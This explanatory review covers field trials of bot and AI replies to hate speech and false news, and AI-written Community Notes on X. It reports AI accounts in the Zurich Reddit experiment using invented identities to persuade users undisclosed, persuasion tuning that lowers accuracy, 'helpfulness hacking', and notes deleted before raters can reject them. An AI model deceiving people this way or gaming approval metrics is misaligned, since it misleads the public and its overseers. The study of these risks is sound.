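
In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2017) found white men who had used an anti-Black slur to harass people on Twitter. He rebuked them from accounts he controlled. The accounts appeared to belong to either a white or a Black man, and some had many more followers than others. Only rebukes from an apparently white man with many followers significantly reduced the use of the slur over the two months of data collection.

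The effect of a rebuke therefore depended on who seemed to send it. This is a problem for defensive agents because the apparent sender was fictional, and an agent honestly labeled as a bot cannot pass as a popular member of the target's own group.

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, compared three kinds of reply in an experiment with 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. They randomly assigned each user to receive an appeal to empathy, a warning of consequences, a humorous reply or no reply. Appeals to empathy increased the deletion of old xenophobic posts by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new ones over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small effects. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

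### Replies to people who shared false news

The Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos built an early live bot called Fátima. According to Poynter (2018), it searched Twitter for links to articles that the organisation had already debunked, and replied with a link to the fact-check when people shared them. It scanned more than 12,000 links and posted nearly 2,500 replies in its first months. Matching links avoids much of the detection problem, because journalists have already judged the article. But we cannot tell from the number of replies whether anyone who received one changed their mind or their habits.

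*Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) measured what people did after a similar reply. MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* describes the design. The researchers identified 2,000 Twitter users, of mixed political views, who had shared one of 11 false political articles. They created bot accounts that looked human, kept them for at least three months and gained at least 1,000 followers for each. The bots then politely replied to the users that the article might not be true and linked to a debunking on the fact-checking site Snopes.

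Over the next 24 hours, the accuracy of the news sources that these users retweeted fell by about 1%. Their retweets also became just over 1% more partisan, and the language in them about 3% more toxic. The posts that users wrote themselves did not get worse.

David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks attention may explain this difference. People take some care over their own posts but retweet quickly, and a public correction may make them think about embarrassment instead of accuracy. The effect was slightly larger when the bot seemed to support the same party as the user, which makes partisan anger a less likely cause.

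These changes are small and cover a single day. They also concern what users shared next, not whether they still believed the original article, so someone could accept the correction and still retweet worse material that day.

According to reading notes on 1cademy's *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* page, the accounts had sent 1,586 corrections, of which 1,454 arrived, by the time they were suspended. The corrections were also unusually late, and the notes put the average gap after the original tweet at about 81 days. A reply to a post from nearly three months ago probably seems stranger than one that arrives within minutes. A fast agent might therefore irritate people less, but it would also correct them while their audience was still watching.

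Visible corrections by volunteers do not seem to improve users' later posting either, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

### GPT-4 replies in Poland

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2023) reports the first of the two field trials that used a language model. The trial targeted hate speech against Ukrainian refugees in Poland, some of which also spread misinformation.

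The system collected recent Polish posts four times a day between 24 August and 19 September 2023, and a classifier flagged those that looked hateful. The software randomly assigned each flagged post to receive a reply or not. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted replies of at most 200 characters, using a store of 23 vetted articles. A human reviewer had 45 minutes to approve or reject each draft. In total, 753 replies went out, and 729 posts served as the control group.

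The researchers wanted to make hateful posts less popular, so they measured how many likes each post gained per new view. They also counted new replies per view, excluding the bot's own.

| Posts compared | Likes per view | Other users' replies per view |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts with at least 10 new views | −23% (significant) | +158% (significant) |
| Original posts with at least 100 new views | −8% (not significant) | +28% (significant on one of two tests) |
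| Posts that were themselves replies, at least 10 new views | +8% (not significant) | +387% (significant) |
| Posts that were themselves replies, at least 100 new views | −16% (not significant) | +40% (not significant) |

The researchers emphasise the 23% drop, but it shrinks to 8% and is no longer statistically significant when posts with fewer than 100 new views are excluded. The effect therefore depends heavily on posts that hardly anyone saw, where a single like changes the ratio a lot. An operator also has the least to gain from replying to those posts.

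The rise in replies is statistically more robust but harder to interpret. Among original posts with at least 10 new views, other users wrote about 8 replies per 1,000 views when the bot had intervened and about 3 when it had not. Podolak and colleagues did not analyse who wrote these replies or which side they took. They suspect that many came from the original author or from people already following the discussion. Some may have been arguments with the bot. The extra discussion does not seem to have widened the posts' audience, since the typical post the bot replied to gained slightly fewer views than the typical post it did not.

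When the bot answered an original post with a link to a source, the increase in replies was 24% higher than when it gave no link, and likes per view were about the same. Links were not assigned at random, so the difference in replies may have arisen because the topics that called for a link were more contentious.

The comparison between the two groups is also flawed. Reviewers excluded misclassified posts from both groups, but in the reply group they also excluded posts for which GPT-4 had drafted a poor reply. The control group had no drafts, so posts that GPT-4 would have answered poorly stayed in. This difference could have biased the result in either direction.

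Reviewers rejected 406 of 1,282 drafts, 238 of them because the original post was not hateful. The classifier had scored 100% precision in testing, but these rejections imply a precision of about 81% in live use. Many of the mistakes came from events missing from the training data. During a dispute over Ukrainian grain, for example, Poles posted complaints that the classifier mistook for hate speech.

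Another 91 drafts were of low quality, 43 were off-topic, and 15 cited an article that did not contain the relevant information. Three were inappropriate, such as one that defended Ukrainians as "our workforce", and the remaining 16 contained false or unverified statements. GPT-4 sometimes tried to refute true statements because they were mildly critical of Ukrainians. This error was rare, but it is the most worrying one for an agent meant to fight disinformation.

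### Tailored replies against generic ones

In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested whether replies that a language model tailors to each post work better than fixed messages. In June and July 2024, they searched X for hateful posts by keyword, checked the results by hand and randomly assigned the users who wrote them to five groups. One group received no reply. The others received a generic appeal to empathy, a generic warning about personal and professional consequences, or a version of either tailored by Meta's Llama 3. The researchers checked the tone of every message, then followed the users for two weeks and analysed 2,664 of them.

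| Reply | Users who deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of users' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04* | +1.9% |
| Generic empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| AI-written warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |
| AI-written empathy | 3.7%* | 8.18 | +9.7% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from no reply, after adjustment for users' characteristics and earlier behaviour.

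The generic warning worked best, reducing hateful posts by about one per user over two weeks. Users who received AI-written empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than users who received nothing (p = 0.035, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3.5% of the time). Generic empathy had almost the same effect, lowering the deletion rate by 2.6 points, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The lower deletion rate is therefore better evidence against using empathy in replies than against using AI to write them.

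Bär and colleagues also compared the AI-written replies with the generic ones. Users who received an AI-written warning posted 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received the generic warning (p = 0.032). After adjustment, AI-written empathy led to toxicity 2.8 points higher than generic empathy did (p = 0.048). The AI-written replies did not differ significantly from no reply on either measure. The difference in hateful posts was no longer significant (p = 0.107) in an analysis that allowed paying X subscribers to react differently.

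These results need some caution because the experiment made 18 comparisons. Each of the three outcomes had four comparisons against no reply and two between AI-written and generic messages. If the replies had no effect at all, about one of the 18 would still cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. Four did, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The experiment gives decent evidence that tailoring by Llama 3 did not help, but much weaker evidence that it did harm or that generic warnings help.

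The two big counterspeech experiments contradict each other. Hangartner and colleagues found that empathy worked and warnings did not, while Bär and colleagues, whose generic messages were inspired by that study, found roughly the opposite. They suggest that X had become more hostile in the meantime. That may be right, but we would also expect small measured effects to reverse between studies if the true effects were close to zero.

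### How far hate speech resembles disinformation

Factual corrections may work better than replies to hate speech, because a person who sincerely shares a false rumour might welcome better information, while a person who posts a slur has usually not made a factual mistake that a reply could correct. *Corrective or Backfire* (2024), an observational study of replies to misinformation on Twitter, gives this some support, as it found that replies with evidence were more likely to have a corrective effect. However, the bots in the experiment by Mosleh and colleagues provided evidence, and their targets' retweets still got slightly worse. Presumably, neither kind of reply will change what a paid propagandist does.

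No field trial seems to have sent AI-written corrections to people who posted false claims and then tracked their behaviour, though one could settle much of this question. In the nearest recent trial, *Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Budak and colleagues, 2025) showed ads on X to 28,582 users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The ads encouraged them to follow a health institution or a health influencer, using either neutral language or language that appealed to independence. The ad that appealed to independence and promoted a well-known institution drew significantly more clicks than the others. But few people clicked on any of the ads, the campaign did not change whom people followed, and the researchers concluded that it was not cost-effective. Ads are very easy to ignore, and unlike public replies, they do not risk embarrassing anyone in public.

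### What onlookers learn

A public reply is aimed at one author but may be read by thousands of other people, so it might be worth posting even if the author reacts badly.

Survey experiments suggest that readers learn from AI corrections. *@Grok Is This True?* studied fact-checks by the AI accounts on X that users can tag to check a post. Its 1,592 US participants held more accurate beliefs after they saw such fact-checks, and the effects were about as large as those of professional fact-checks in earlier studies. A researcher who showed a simulated feed to 1,450 Republicans concludes that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce their engagement with misinformation from other Republicans (LSE USAPP blog, 2025).

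An agent that changes readers' beliefs this effectively needs to be right, because readers can also learn from a wrong correction. Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity gave the same verdict on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other called it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. Human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time, so part of the disagreement comes from hard cases.

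Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, also studied hate speech but looked more closely at how bystanders react. They recruited 52 people, mostly Chinese university students, who disliked hate speech but rarely spoke up against it. Each participant read eight hateful posts on a simulated version of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. A bot with a clear platform label answered each post with a reply written by OpenAI's GPT-5.

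Participants found the bot fairly credible (3.3 out of 5) but rated the strength of its reasons only 2.8. They preferred replies that used facts and reasoning to those that appealed to emotion, particularly when the tone was friendly. Expressions of solidarity often failed to impress them, and one participant said it made no difference whom the bot stood with, since it was only typing words.

The bot's effect on people's willingness to join in was small on average, and the interviews suggest why. A good reply encouraged some participants to add their own, while others felt that the bot had dealt with the matter. A bad reply made some doubt that they could answer a post that even the AI could not, while others stepped in to correct the bot. An operator who hopes to encourage people to reply could therefore end up replacing some of them, one of the dangers that Schroeder and colleagues saw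 in defensive swarms.

This small study used an artificial page and young participants who already opposed hate speech, so we can learn little from it about readers who are undecided about a false claim.

### What better tailoring can and cannot do

Llama 3 received only the post it was answering, so its replies may have failed because they lacked context from the conversation. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by using 36 versions of a system based on Llama 2 to reply to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. Some versions received the previous messages in the thread or earlier comments by the same user. Others had extra training on examples of counterspeech or on ordinary Reddit exchanges.

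About 4,800 online workers then rated replies from seven of the versions. When they saw only the comment and the reply, they rated one version significantly more likely than the generic version to persuade the comment's author. This version used the thread and the user's past comments but had no extra training. When the workers also saw the context, they rated only the version that used the thread alone significantly more likely to persuade than the generic one. The versions with extra training sounded more human but did worse than the generic one on nearly every other measure.

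One of the failures is especially relevant to agents that improve themselves. A version with extra training and full context ranked among the best on automatic measures, such as similarity to the user's own language. Yet 91% of its replies showed no sign of trying to moderate the discussion, and 9% were themselves toxic. The automatic rankings were mostly the reverse of the human ones, so an agent that tuned itself on such scores could get steadily worse while its scores improved.

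The workers were guessing whether a reply would persuade somebody else, so these results do not show that anyone changed their mind. There is some evidence that personalised replies can change the minds of willing participants. In an experiment reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received personalised replies from a bot moved 0.35 points towards the correct answer, compared with 0.1 points in the control group. They were also more likely to say they had changed their mind about something.

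### Conversations that change minds

The best-known evidence that AI can persuade people out of false beliefs is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. As Nieman Lab reports, the researchers then randomly assigned them to a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about either that theory or a neutral topic. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

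In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Chatbots to Employ Bypassing and Correction Strategies*, Calabrese, Xue and colleagues (2026) later extended the approach to misinformation about contraceptives. One chatbot combined a correction with "bypassing", which means offering accurate information that supports the opposite conclusion instead of attacking the false claim. This chatbot reduced belief in the misinformation, and participants found it warmer and more competent than one that only corrected them.

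These results are much better than any from the field trials on X. But the participants had agreed to take part and knew they were in a study.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users had not agreed to take part, and the researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that a language model had written them.

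Some of the accounts claimed identities that gave their arguments extra weight, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first predicted details such as the user's age, gender, ethnicity and political views from their posting history. In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, measured by the awards forum members give for persuasive arguments.

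The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments. Its moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it, and objected that the researchers had not asked users for consent. The researchers answered that they had checked every comment by hand and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

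The draft's results are hard to rely on because they were never peer reviewed and the false identities may account for much of the persuasive effect. The ethical problem is clearer, since forum members had invited other people to challenge their opinions but had not agreed to let software profile them or invent a history of sexual violence to win the argument.

Researchers in the other trials made different compromises. Bär and colleagues gave their accounts neutral names and had them post about sunsets to look natural. An ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers told users about the experiment afterwards and removed 15 who opted out. They also argued that users consent to public replies when they accept X's terms of service. That consent covers receiving a reply from a stranger, but it is hard to argue that it covers being a subject in an experiment.

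Podolak and colleagues were more open, since they described their account as a bot in its profile. But they prompted GPT-4 to write as a Polish person in their twenties, so someone who read a reply without clicking on the profile could easily have thought a human wrote it.

An agent that fights disinformation under a false identity deceives the people it is meant to protect. People who discover the deception will have good reason to doubt the operator's other statements, including the accurate ones, even if the operator thinks a true correction justifies it.

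### Why conversations work better than replies

The simplest explanation is that people dislike corrections they did not ask for. Participants in the conspiracy experiment had agreed to talk, and users of r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments, whereas every trial on X interrupted people. This explanation fits most of the evidence but not all of it, because Munger also interrupted people and still found improvements, as did Hangartner and colleagues. It also suggests that defensive agents will struggle to persuade people who spread disinformation on purpose, since they are the least likely to volunteer for a conversation about it.

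Whether a correction is public may also matter. Rand contrasts the Twitter corrections with earlier research in which neutral reminders about accuracy improved the quality of the news people shared. Those reminders did not single anyone out in front of others. But the Zurich comments were also public, and they seem to have persuaded people. A good test would randomly send the same correction as either a public reply or a private message, but none of these trials did so.

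Bär and colleagues suggest that users recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Mosleh and colleagues' bots looked human and still had a bad effect, while the conspiracy believers knew they were talking to an AI and many were persuaded. Being a machine may even reduce hostility. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compares people who corrected others directly with people who called on Grok to do it, and presents Grok as a way to avoid personal attacks. The study covered only 100 corrections and did not assign them at random, so people who call on Grok may differ from those who don't. Recognising a bot probably does the most damage when the bot claims to have feelings, which participants in the Zhihu study complained about. An operator could measure how disclosure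 changes people's reactions by adding a bot label to a random half of otherwise identical replies.

Weak models are a less convincing explanation, because the conspiracy experiment got good results with a model of the same generation as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and noticed no difference in the quality of its replies. Still, all these models are now old, and a current one would probably produce fewer of the clumsy drafts that the Polish reviewers rejected. Tone also explains little. Rand told the NZ Herald that the chatbot's politeness was probably not an important factor, based on a follow-up experiment.

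Length seems more important. Bär and colleagues limited Llama 3's replies to 30–40 words, too few to find out why someone believes a claim and answer those reasons. A chatbot with three rounds of conversation can respond to the particular evidence the person finds convincing.

Part of the gap may also arise because the conversation experiments asked people what they believed, while the field trials tracked what people did. Someone can honestly report less confidence in a conspiracy theory and keep sharing posts about it. If researchers followed participants' social media accounts after a long conversation, they might find a much smaller effect.

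### When persuasion costs accuracy

If detailed arguments persuade people, an operator will be tempted to train an agent to produce more of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

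This is probably because a model pushed to supply many facts runs out of well-supported ones. Readers rarely check each claim, so even a weak one can make the case seem stronger. The experiment tested political opinions rather than corrections of false statements, but writing a correction doesn't remove the pressure to supply many facts.

An agent that learns from its results may learn to exaggerate if its operator rewards replies that change minds or attract likes. This is a serious problem, and the scoring in Kronfeld and colleagues' system for answering pro-Russian narratives carries the same risk.

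The trade-off is not inevitable. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims GPT-4 Turbo made in the conspiracy experiment and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. In an interview for The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), Rand said most evaluations he had seen rated the information from commercial models as pretty good. He also warned that these models aim to please their users, and that someone could instruct them not to be fully accurate or neutral.

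An operator can guard against this by measuring accuracy separately and rejecting any change that makes the agent more persuasive but less truthful. Accuracy is fairly easy to measure in a 200-character reply with one claim and one link. A long conversation is harder because it may contain dozens of claims, many specific to one person, and the agent sends each message before anyone has time to check it.

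## What happens when AI writes the corrections and people choose which appear?

An agent that replies on its own puts its message in front of readers before anyone has checked it. On Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, an AI program can research, write and submit a note without human approval, but X shows the note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

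This is the largest live case of AI-written corrections. It is only partly a case of agents acting against disinformation, because notes go on misleading posts of every kind, from crypto scams to old videos with new captions, and neither the writer nor the raters have to decide whether the poster meant to deceive.

### The bridging algorithm

Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. With a simple average, the larger political camp would usually win. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes that appeal to both camps. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a design paper that three X employees co-wrote, give its core formula:

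predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The terms f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the algorithm infers from patterns in past ratings. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, captures what the other terms cannot explain. It stays low if only right-leaning raters like the note, because f_u × f_n accounts for their ratings, but rises if left-leaning raters like it too.

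A note generally needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear. The calculation pulls every score towards zero, as if about nine ratings of zero had been added, according to Laprevotte (2026) in *Needs More Ratings*. Suppose raters score a note 0.6 higher on average than the model's other terms predict. With 10 ratings, its score is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 19, or about 0.32, so it stays hidden. With 20 equally favourable ratings, its score rises to about 0.41 and it can appear. X has since added a second model that can publish some notes with fewer ratings.

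Most notes never get a verdict, and about 88% are classed as "Needs More Ratings". Some have hardly any ratings. Others have dozens, but a separate filter blocks them because most of those ratings come from one political side.

### How an AI writer gains access

X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Miller and the five co-authors work on Community Notes for X.

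An operator needs an X account that has a verified phone number and email address and is not already a contributor. The new writer then submits trial notes, and software checks the latest 50. At least 95% must contain links that open, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that raters have found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

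None of these checks assesses whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 published notes and only five failed on ClaimOpinion. Most of the others either never submitted 50 trial notes or passed but published nothing.

After the trial, a daily quota limits how many notes the writer can submit to raters. It depends mainly on the hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) ÷ (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

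A writer with 15 helpful, 5 unhelpful and 80 undecided notes has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. The daily limit is 200 at a hit rate of 15% and reaches its maximum of 500 at 20%. New writers start with a limit of 10, and a writer's limit drops to two if raters reject eight of its last ten notes that got a verdict. By the same formula, the average human writer would have a hit rate of about 1.4% and could submit around five notes a day.

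The quota gives operators a reason to avoid bitterly partisan claims, because a note on such a claim can receive many ratings without a verdict, which lowers the hit rate.

### One post's path through the Community Writer

X itself runs the largest AI writer, Community Writer. If an account posts video of an old flood as if it had happened today, one reply asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether it is true can be enough to put the post in the largest of the four feeds X offers to AI writers. That feed held about 24,000 posts a day in June 2026. If more people ask for a note, the post also enters smaller feeds, where misleading posts are more common. The smallest held about 430 posts a day, but the median post there was ten hours old, compared with three hours in the largest.

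The Community Writer collects posts, and a model predicts from each post's text, author and engagement whether it will end up with a helpful note. In the largest feed, this model discards 83% of posts. Two versions of Grok then research the rest. One is a general model with long instructions, and the other has extra training on Community Notes data. Both can search the web and X. Each drafts up to three notes or declines to write any, and ClaimOpinion picks the best note from each version.

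Several filters then screen the drafts. One predicts whether people will find the note helpful and is more lenient when many users have requested one. Another compares the draft with the writer's last 100 successful notes and last 100 failed ones. A third checks screenshots of the post and the cited pages. For the flood video, this filter would require the source to contain exactly the same footage.

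If a draft passes, the Community Writer submits it without human approval. Once the note has three ratings, another model checks every minute whether it is likely to fail and deletes it if so. Deleted notes still count against the quota. The Community Writer may submit an improved version after one hour and again after three.

Over four weeks in June, the largest feed supplied about 683,000 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes on about 77,000 of them, submitted notes on 8,981, and got a helpful note on 946. Across all feeds, it drafted notes about 240,000 times, submitted them about 40,000 times, and got a helpful note about 3,600 times. That is more than 1,400 submissions a day, so X could not have done this with one account, which is limited to 500 a day.

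### How the notes compare with human ones

In the same four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, though its notes received only 22% of ratings. On posts where both it and someone else proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it had deleted.

Two outside studies cover earlier periods. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025. Grok gathered evidence, and a small OpenAI model decided whether to write a note and, if so, drafted it. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street, covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts.

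The studies seem to contradict each other on whether AI notes do better:

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes that X showed (R Street) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of notes that X showed, same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Share of verdicts that were "helpful" (R Street) | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Share of verdicts that were "helpful", calculated from Li and Bakker's figures | 92% | 81% |

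The share of notes that X shows depends heavily on when they are written and on which posts. AI writers in Li and Bakker's trial had to wait until users had flagged a post, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings (a median of 51, against 22). Because the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings, the later AI notes were at a disadvantage. R Street's human notes, however, include many on obscure posts, and few people rated those notes.

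Some of the notes that R Street counted as human were automated. R Street identified AI writers by their official registration, but *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup*, from Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception, found that the most active contributor was a company that used an automated process to post warnings about crypto scams. The company's website was among the sources cited most in the notes that R Street counted as human.

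Counting only notes with a verdict removes the problem of missing ratings. But a writer can score well on this measure by sticking to uncontroversial posts, or by deleting notes before raters can reject them, as the Community Writer does. R Street goes further and estimates that 6,193 more AI notes would have appeared if raters had evaluated 7,040 neglected ones. This assumes that neglected notes are as good as the rest, but some probably lack ratings because people saw no need for them.

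Li and Bakker's analysis of individual ratings is better evidence on quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. AI notes also had a higher average share of "helpful" ratings among right-leaning raters, but in the statistical model their advantage with this group was only about 0.01. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, 71% of comparisons were ties, 16% favoured the AI note and 13% the human one. Raters therefore found the AI notes at least as good as the human ones, and probably a little better, but the difference was much smaller than a reader might infer from the 88.8% figure.

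### Why "helpful" does not mean "true"

A note is rated helpful only if people from different camps approve of it, and they may not approve of a true one. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late update of 24,000 votes contained none for the candidate Spencer Pratt. The posts had misread the Associated Press website, and the AP, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. According to DiResta in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, about fifty notes were written to correct it, but X showed none of them because raters could not agree.

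False notes can do harm even when raters don't approve them. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-written draft that dated an MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017, though the video was from October 2025. Raters never approved the note, but contributors can see drafts, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted. Raters also rejected other AI drafts, which stated that Donald Trump was no longer president.

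Approved notes seem to be mostly accurate. In a study of notes on Covid-19 vaccines that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% were entirely accurate, though the study came out before AI writers existed. None of the three evaluations of AI notes checked the notes' facts independently, but Li and Bakker recorded why raters criticised a note. Raters preferred the AI notes' sources and neutral tone, but they ticked "incorrect" about as often for AI notes (24.0%) as for human ones (22.6%).

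This matters because one of X's two Grok writers learned from ratings what people find helpful. Li, De and colleagues had warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained for approval becomes good at writing notes that look neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Training a chatbot to persuade carries the same danger. Nobody has shown that helpfulness hacking has happened on X, but a rise in helpfulness ratings would not reveal it.

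### What a visible note does

Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In another, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average, and the odds that authors deleted their posts rose by 103%. If 10% of authors would have deleted their post without a note, that increase brings the share to about 18%. Both studies used data from before AI writers joined, but readers see much the same kind of note whether a person or an AI wrote it.

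A note's benefit depends on when it appears. Research that Laprevotte cites found that notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, total engagement falls by only about 9%. If the note appeared with half the engagement still to come, the same 46% cut would lower the total by 23%.

AI can write a note faster, but it doesn't speed up the rating, which people do. R Street found that the median time from submission to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, not a significant difference.

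### Notes that nobody needed

Raters who marked an AI note as unhelpful most often said that the post did not need a note. They gave this reason in 50.6% of unhelpful ratings for AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Li and Bakker found the same weakness in their own AI writer, even though it had declined to write notes on 36% of the posts it received.

Many of these notes were accurate. One explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was a joke. Another pointed out that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there. The writers were checking literal statements, but these posts made their point in other ways.

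X's design may encourage this. AI writers can only label posts as misleading, whereas about 18% of human notes call a post "not misleading". AI writers can still skip a post, so an operator can reduce the problem with better filters. Young describes adding much stricter filters in *World's First AI Community Note*, after an early version of the bot produced too many mediocre notes.

One of R Street's results seems to suggest the opposite, as AI notes on satire and jokes succeeded far more often than human ones (25.9% against 6.6%). But R Street sorted notes by keywords in the note itself, so this category would include notes that identify a post as satire and probably leave out those that treat a joke as a serious claim.

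Unneeded notes take up time that volunteers could spend rating useful ones. Raters marked AI notes as unneeded 277,282 times in seven months. R Street estimates that this took about 6,900 hours, assuming 1.5 minutes per rating, but the true figure could easily be half or double that. AI writers can produce far more notes than volunteers can rate.

### Who writes the notes

In 2024, before AI began writing Community Notes, the top 1% of authors already wrote almost a third of all helpful notes, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk*. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that by November 2025 an AI account was the most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes since the start of September. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

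At that point, the operators appeared to be hobbyists and researchers. X's paper and code later showed that most of the notes came from X itself. DiResta (2026) calculates in *Briefing* that six accounts running the Community Writer produced more than 90% of AI notes in September and 55% of all helpful notes.

Miller and colleagues give X's main answer, which is that human ratings alone determine which notes appear. They also stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quota as everyone else, and they have released its code. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers" and pointed to the growing number that appear. That growth is weak evidence of their value, since the number also rises when X submits more notes.

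The same rules also cost outsiders more. DiResta would have to pay for Grok or for access to X's posts, which are among the most useful sources for notes, while X's engineers get both free. X also has a model specially trained on Community Notes data, but forbids outsiders to train their own frontier models on X content. DiResta's bot competes with X's for raters, so she has a stake in this argument, but anyone can check her counts against X's public data. She found that about 9% of X's notes succeed, roughly the same rate as for other leading bots, so the company's advantage seems to lie more in volume and speed than in quality.

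Raters can only choose among submitted notes. If X writes most of them, its choice of posts, sources and models influences what readers see, even if it never interferes with a rating. The Community Writer looks for posts on which raters are likely to agree. This is sensible when raters have little time, but it may leave the most divisive falsehoods for others to correct.

X also wrote the main evaluation of its own AI note writer. In it, Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the writer only with all other AI writers combined, and did not adjust for costs or for the feeds each one used. They say AI notes add to human work, because 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. But people may not bother to propose a note once an AI note is there.

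Helpful notes from writers other than X's accounts seem to have fallen modestly. The total number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025, just before AI writers joined, and September 2026. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the new total, everyone else wrote about 84 helpful notes for every 100 that people wrote before. AI may not have caused this decline, because Community Notes was already losing human authors.

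### Notes that people help to revise

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which let people help write notes as well as rate them. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Others rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions from the first three months.

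The final versions scored better than the first drafts, so the suggestions seem to have helped. Grok adopted about 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31% of those about wording. It rarely acted on objections that the post needed no note, though these made up much of the second-largest group of suggestions. Raters could reject a note they thought unnecessary, but they rarely persuaded Grok to drop or rethink it.

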